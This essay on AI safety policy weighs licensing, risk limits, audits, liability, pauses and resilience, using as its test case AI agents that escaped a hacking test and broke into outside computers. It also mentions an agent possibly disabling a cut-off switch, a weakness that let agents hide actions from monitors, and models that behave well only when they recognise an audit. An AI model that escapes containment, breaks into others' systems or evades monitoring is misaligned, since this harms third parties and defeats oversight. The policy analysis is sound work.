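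This argument is too pessimistic about ordinary harms. Customers leave a company whose product loses their files, and injured people can sue. Kroll and colleagues add that leading AI researchers can choose their employers and do leave companies they think aren't serious about safety. But these incentives are weakest for the worst harm, extinction, because no customers or courts would remain.

Even a business that profits from safety can lose interest in it. Insurers helped make British boilers safer because explosions cost them money. But Perrow describes a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers) that discovered it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by judging risks well. It hired more traders, cut its property inspectors and accepted riskier buildings. Fires and explosions increased, and the public bore the losses.

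### Gradual effects on work and power

Some harms occur even when the machine works properly. Chen and Metcalf trace the word "sociotechnical" to British researchers who studied a coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had bought large new machines that should have raised output, but productivity gains kept disappearing. The miners had worked in small teams that were paid by weight and took pride in competing with one another. The machines had no faults, but they needed many people at once, which broke up the teams, and the unhappy miners slowed down.

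AI could change work in similar ways even if every model obeyed its instructions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT described one mechanism at the Stanford workshop. He and Simon Zhuang had proved, under certain assumptions, that a machine that maximises an incomplete measure of what people want will eventually make things very bad for them, because it sacrifices whatever the measure leaves out. Hadfield-Menell noted that the proof also holds if the measure leaves out a group of people.

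Suppose a delivery company's AI can divide ten spare hours a week between faster deliveries and rest for the drivers. If its score counts only speed, it will put all ten hours into deliveries. The drivers miss out on the gains and also lose the rest they had before. Audience members objected that the proof assumes the things people want are independent of each other. If tired drivers made slower deliveries, the AI would leave them some rest. The company could also add rest to the score, though it might not unless the drivers had some power to insist.

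An AI that perfectly obeyed its developer could concentrate power in one person's hands, much as if, in Krueger's hypothetical, Altman woke up a million times smarter. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how political power could also shift slowly. Governments listen to their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work, governments would have less reason to listen, even if no AI seized power and no single decision caused the change.

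Nobody has seen this happen with AI. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because their governments depend less on taxing people's work. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. The process may therefore depend on the institutions a country already has, which no alignment test would measure.

### Whether good management is enough

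Some system-safety writers hope that AI companies can learn from *high-reliability organisations*, such as the crews of aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few disasters. Dulac and colleagues doubt that the lessons transfer. The researchers who made these organisations famous said that their members "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". In peacetime, a carrier's officers can also delay landings in bad weather.

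The space shuttle is a closer comparison to AI, because its engineers had much less knowledge to work with. About 4,000 of its components could destroy the shuttle if they failed, and NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force that let it fly with unresolved problems in them. Insulating foam had been falling off the fuel tank during launches for two decades, and engineers still didn't fully understand why. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing all seven people aboard. Better managers might have taken the foam more seriously, but improving the culture would not have given engineers the knowledge they lacked.

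If nobody can predict what a model will do, even a well-run company can't reliably control it. This is the best objection to expecting organisations to solve the problem. Dulac and colleagues partly answer it by noting that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship could sink. Backups and cut-off switches work on the same principle. However, a capable AI agent might disable the switch, and the company would need technical research to find out whether it could. Without that knowledge, a good organisation can still decline to launch.

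### Whether technical work is the wrong place to start

The claim that technical work is insufficient holds despite these replies. Engineers can turn many social concerns into technical requirements, but somebody has to choose the requirements, pay for them and keep them in force under pressure. Some technical researchers agree. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Andrew Critch (2024) addresses colleagues who want a technical field that is sure to help humanity, whatever companies and governments do with their work, and warns them that "no such field exists". In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Krueger and other technical researchers, propose extending existing safety work to cover the systems around AI.

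The claim that technical work is the wrong starting point is only partly right. The designers of a program that selects patients for extra care should start with the patients. But Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" itself, because they think risk arises only within a particular system in use. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this view, because it began in a test, before OpenAI had put the agents to any practical use.

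A system-safety engineer could still analyse that attack by treating the laboratory as the system. She would start with the rule that no agent may reach an outside computer, then ask who sets up the network, who checks it and who can stop a test. That rule would apply to almost any general-purpose model, whatever its intended use, so Dobbe is wrong to suggest that nobody can set safety requirements without knowing the use. She would also need to know whether the model could get past the barriers, which she could learn only by studying the model.

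## What safety rules beyond technical work would require

OpenAI decided for itself how to isolate the agents in its July test and who could stop the test. People who think that isn't good enough have proposed requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before they run it. They have also proposed that governments set limits on risk, require outside audits, make companies pay for harm, or slow AI development. Another proposal is to make the rest of society more resilient to harm from AI.

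A useful test for all of these is an accident in which a company tests how well an AI agent can break into computers, and the agent escapes and breaks into someone else's. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, OpenAI's agent escaped in July 2026 through a previously unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins. Staff had left an internet connection open by mistake, and the models had used weak passwords or entry points that required no password.

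### Proof of safety before operation

An American company can't run a commercial reactor until it has convinced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the plant is safe. The commission doesn't have to prove that the plant is dangerous. Hatz found the same idea among AI researchers, who call it *affirmative safety*. A developer would have to show that its activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance.

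Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to convince a regulator before the July test that its agents couldn't reach an outside computer. Its safety case would have covered the network, the monitoring and the people with authority to stop the test. The regulator might well have missed a flaw that nobody knew about. But even without a theory of how the model thinks, it could have refused to approve any test of hacking skills on machines with a route to the internet. A licence could have prevented the attack if the regulator had known enough to insist on that condition and the company had done what it promised.

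Trial runs would have been weaker evidence. Anthropic's three break-ins amount to about one in 47,000 runs. If it had first done 3,000 trial runs with the same failure rate, it would have had a 94 per cent chance of seeing none.

A disconnected network is fairly easy to prove safe. But many customers want an agent that books travel or repairs software on other people's computers, which requires a connection. To prove that agent safe, its developer would have to prove something about its behaviour, and nobody yet knows how.

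Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence to train or test a frontier model. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that this duty starts with a model's first large training run. In the United States, President Trump in June ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring (2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

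Licensing is expensive, which favours large companies. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million and two million hours of work getting one design approved. OpenAI could afford that, but a university couldn't. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would serve as a "moat" against competitors. A regulator could exempt smaller developers, as Anthropic proposes, but the exemption would have to shrink over time because training a model with a given ability keeps getting cheaper.

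### Coal and the price of nuclear caution

Nuclear power is also the best-known example used to argue against strict licensing. Critics say safety rules made reactors so expensive that power companies burned coal instead, and that coal smoke killed far more people than reactors would have.

Coal's death toll is well established. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that coal causes 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, climate scientists at NASA, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels. In "Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates" (2017), Peter Lang concluded that it could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015 if reactors had kept getting cheaper and spreading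 as fast as they did in the 1960s.

The dispute is about how much of this to blame on regulation. Lang calculated his figure by assuming that rapid early progress would have lasted for four more decades. In the United States, demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973 and borrowing became expensive, so power companies cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) traced more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. They found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. A critic of regulation could reply that inspectors and paperwork are one reason builders need so much supervision. But South Korea also regulated its reactors, and its construction costs fell.

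Governments also chose to let coal plants pollute. A 2023 study in *Science* by Lucas Henneman and colleagues linked 460,000 deaths among older Americans to coal plants between 1999 and 2020. The toll averaged more than 43,000 a year through 2007, then fell to about 1,600 in 2020 as plants closed or installed equipment to clean their smoke. Many of the deaths that critics blame on strict reactor rules could equally be blamed on weak coal rules.

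A weaker form of the argument holds despite these objections. If regulation accounts for only a tenth of Lang's highest figure, it still led to 950,000 deaths. United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl. Too much caution about reactors may therefore have led to many more deaths than the worst reactor accident.

How far this argument applies to AI depends on the rule. Requiring a licence for every medical model could delay treatments, and so patients would die, but requiring companies to disconnect hacking tests from the internet would delay hardly anything. The argument also has the same weakness as Andreessen's version, because the worst AI accident may not be as limited as Chernobyl was.

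### Fixed limits on intolerable risk

A regulator that grants licences needs to know when to refuse them. Some researchers want governments to name in advance the risks that no benefit could justify. These limits can be a maximum probability of harm, like those regulators set for chemical plants, or a ban on any model with a particular ability.

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed several abilities that AI systems should not have. One was the ability to carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses without human help. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds.

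A ban on models that can attack computers by themselves would have prevented the July attack if OpenAI had discovered the ability and stopped in time. But companies discover this ability by testing for it, and OpenAI's agents escaped during such a test. The ban would therefore need a rule requiring companies to isolate the tests. It would also deprive defenders of a useful tool, because they could use the same agents to find flaws and fix them.

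In practice, companies have used thresholds to decide when to add precautions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI moved Astra's training and testing to more secure systems, and released the model publicly in September with limits on its hacking. That decision may have been reasonable, but it didn't treat the Critical level as a fixed limit.

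A legal limit on the probability of disaster would allow useful AI abilities as long as the risk stayed below that limit. No law sets one yet. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as one incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a maximum probability for such an incident, and no developer could show that it had met one.

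### Audits and incident reports

An auditor checks whether a company does what it claims, which requires access to its staff, records and systems. If the auditor finds a fault, someone must have the power to make the company fix it. In the example, an auditor could have compared the network's settings with the plan and found the connection that Anthropic left open. The flaw at OpenAI would have been much harder to find in advance.

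Incident reports can't prevent the first accident, but they can prevent or reveal others. Anthropic seems to have searched its test records because OpenAI had announced the attack on Hugging Face, and the search revealed its own three break-ins.

In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law requiring outside safety audits of AI companies, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

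SB 53 did not cover the July attack because the law counts loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures somebody (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, says that leaving such attacks out of SB 53 was a mistake. SB 53 also lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*).

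OpenAI opposed the 2024 bill but now wants a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that in November California published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers.

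The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, whereas California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

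Lawyers disagree about whether those powers cover a test. The AI Act regulates products and largely exempts research and testing done before they go on sale. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during a test but do apply if the model escapes and affects the European market. On that reading, the AI Office has no authority over a test until harm has started, at which point it can investigate the escape and demand repairs.

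The AI Office first asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents, which they supplied voluntarily. It found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November it also asked both companies how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies do report incidents but sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She also said that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on the RubyGems incident, according to Soares. Reporters covering the requests in mid-October knew of no finding that either company had broken the law.

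Six American companies also promised audits when they signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would check the monitoring and the internal team's work, and an independent committee of the board would make sure the company fixes any problems the audits find. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

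Letting companies choose and pay their auditors is risky, as Congress recognised when it stopped boat owners from paying steamboat inspectors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less.

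In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs an auditing firm, asks who will audit the accord's auditors. Her firm sells the accredited checks she is writing about, so she has an interest in the answer, but the Gujarat experiment suggests the question is the right one. Hatz describes proposals for private auditors to check a company's management and security under public supervision, while a government body tests the most dangerous models itself.

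A pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems shows that outsiders can find many weaknesses but can do little about them. METR and Redwood Research found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

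### Liability and insurance

A liability rule makes a company pay for the damage it causes. In most American cases, the victim has to show that the company was careless. Under *strict liability*, the company pays even if it took reasonable care. Hugging Face could use either rule to seek its investigation and repair costs from OpenAI. That money would come after the attack, so liability prevents harm only if the fear of paying makes companies more careful.

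The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. If an AI agent escaped, courts would have to decide whether that argument excuses the company or whether to examine what the company did to contain the agent. Hugging Face would gain little either way, because the directive compensates individuals, not businesses.

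In the United States, a new federal task force is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies, and the FTC is investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

Nuclear law is one possible model for handling larger accidents. It directs claims to the plant's operator, limits total liability and requires insurance. American reactor owners also share a pool that makes all of them pay for an accident at any one plant, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. The insurance and the pool together cover about $16 billion. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion. After an American accident of that size, victims or taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

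No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of its customers. The law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes making companies pay extra for small accidents that could have been far worse. If a test has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to an ordinary break-in and a one in a million chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of the disaster is $1 million per test. If a court could collect money only after ordinary break-ins, it would have to charge $100 million for each one, on top of the actual damage, to make the company take the disaster into account.

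Weil's proposal would give a company a financial reason to prevent a catastrophe that no court could deal with afterwards. But the $100 million charge depends on the estimated chance of one in a million. If the real chance were one in a billion, the correct charge would be $100,000, and neither side's expert witnesses could prove which estimate was right.

### Slowing down or stopping

A company that finds a serious fault can stop work until it has fixed the fault, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. After the July attack, it let each kind of work resume only once that work met new security requirements, which the company says "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Its staff are now expected to halt any activity that triggers the most serious alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

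The second pause followed the September escape and ended on 1 October. During it, the agents that OpenAI uses to test its barriers found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it has fixed. The pauses led to repairs, but they couldn't undo the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to restart.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change has some logic, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But if every company followed the same policy, none would pause while the race was close.

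Amodei tried to address this problem in his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would too. Neither commitment requires a company to slow down. According to KTVU, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois had already called for an industry pact on pace, with outside organisations to verify it.

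Rival AI companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. AI companies had asked for an exemption, but the Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times prefers letting them share standards under White House supervision.

Others want Congress to decide. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would forbid developing superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place, and create an agency to oversee the technology. The ban on superintelligence wouldn't have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI's agents were far from superintelligent. A pause could have prevented it if the pause had covered testing and started before OpenAI trained the models.

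A ban also needs a definition of superintelligence. Trump has confused matters by ordering federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, as IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes.

China is the hardest problem for a slowdown. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued, the world might get the same dangerous systems a little later, built by people American law can't reach. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that the race with China is also why Washington doesn't restrain its own companies, so the two countries have to reach an agreement first. A *Financial Times* column that quotes him, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, favours a treaty but expects regulation will probably fail.

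Supporters of a pause reply that an AI nobody controlled would also endanger China. The two governments agreed in September to hold talks on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. That is a modest start, since a channel for incidents doesn't limit what either country builds.

The objection about China is much weaker against the other measures. If an American company keeps its hacking tests off the internet, Americans are safer whatever Chinese companies do, and the company loses very little time. The objection is strongest against rules that cause long delays or forbid a whole class of model.

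### Who would hold the power

Strict rules require a powerful enforcer, so Altman's fear of concentrated power applies to governments as much as to Anthropic. An agency that can refuse a licence can also favour a company whose owners support the president. A worldwide ban would require inspectors in data centres, and a government that kept one laboratory open for permitted research would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology of its time.

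Hatz notes a similar danger between countries. If a few advanced states restricted access to AI chips, they could worsen global inequality. Critics make the same charge against the system for controlling nuclear weapons. Some proposals she reviewed would require the states that control AI to share its benefits widely.

A handful of companies already train the strongest models, so doing nothing wouldn't spread power out. A legislature can limit how a regulator uses its authority by requiring it to publish its reasons and letting companies appeal. It can also keep the regulator separate from people with a stake in the industry's success. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until the mid-1970s, when Congress split it up because critics didn't trust it to do both.

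Some safety rules put liberty at more risk than others. An audit mainly reduces a company's privacy and leaves it free to build what it likes, while a ban gives a government control over the whole field. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, thinks there is no risk of superintelligence and that the danger comes from the people who control the technology. Someone who agrees with her could still support audits and strict liability but oppose a single government laboratory.

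### Resilience

Resilience depends on the organisations an AI agent might attack, such as hospitals, banks and software companies. They have to keep backups, install security fixes quickly and practise recovering from an attack, or the damage will spread further and last longer. They can test their preparation by running drills and timing the recovery.

In the example, ordinary precautions would have stopped some break-ins and limited others. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and entry points with no password, which the victims could have fixed cheaply. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen login details and a previously unknown flaw, so strong passwords wouldn't have kept them out. But the company detected the attack through its monitoring and was able to respond.

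A flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, shows how slowly repairs can spread. Programmers corrected the mistake in Brotli's source code in February 2026 without realising it was a security problem, but nobody released a new version, so attackers could have used the flaw for months afterwards. OpenAI's agents found it during the autumn pause, and Brotli's maintainers issued updates after the company told them about it.

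Bloomberg's editors want the government to strengthen critical infrastructure, give defensive tools to as many legitimate users as possible, and buy software only from companies with good security. These measures, the least disputed of the proposals, work against any attacker, including a criminal using a Chinese model, and don't depend on a treaty. But hospitals and towns that earn nothing from AI would bear most of the cost, and good backups wouldn't help people who had permanently lost control of the systems they rely on.

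### Tests that do not yet exist

Several of these measures assume that somebody can measure things that nobody can measure yet. Others could begin immediately.

| Measure | Effect on an escape like the one in July | What nobody can yet test reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before operation | Could prevent it, by requiring a disconnected network | Whether an agent with internet access will stay within its permissions |
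| Fixed limits on risk | Could prevent it, if the company applied the limit before the test | The probability that people will lose control of a model |
| Audits and reports | Could catch a known weakness, and make a repeat less likely | Whether a model behaves well only because it recognises the audit |
| Liability and insurance | Punishes the company and pays the victim | How close a small accident came to being a catastrophe |
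| Slowdown or ban | Prevents it while the tests are stopped | When it is safe to start again |
| Resilience | Blocks simple break-ins and limits the others | How well today's defences would hold against a much stronger agent |

Without any advance in AI research, governments could require tests on disconnected systems, prompt incident reports, independently paid auditors and insurance for ordinary damage. But licensing the release of a powerful agent, or ending a long pause, would require evidence about how the agent will behave, and that evidence is getting harder to collect. Virkkunen says in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that models have become so advanced that evaluating them takes great expertise and enough time. Her officials have sent the leading developers guidance on how outside evaluations should work.
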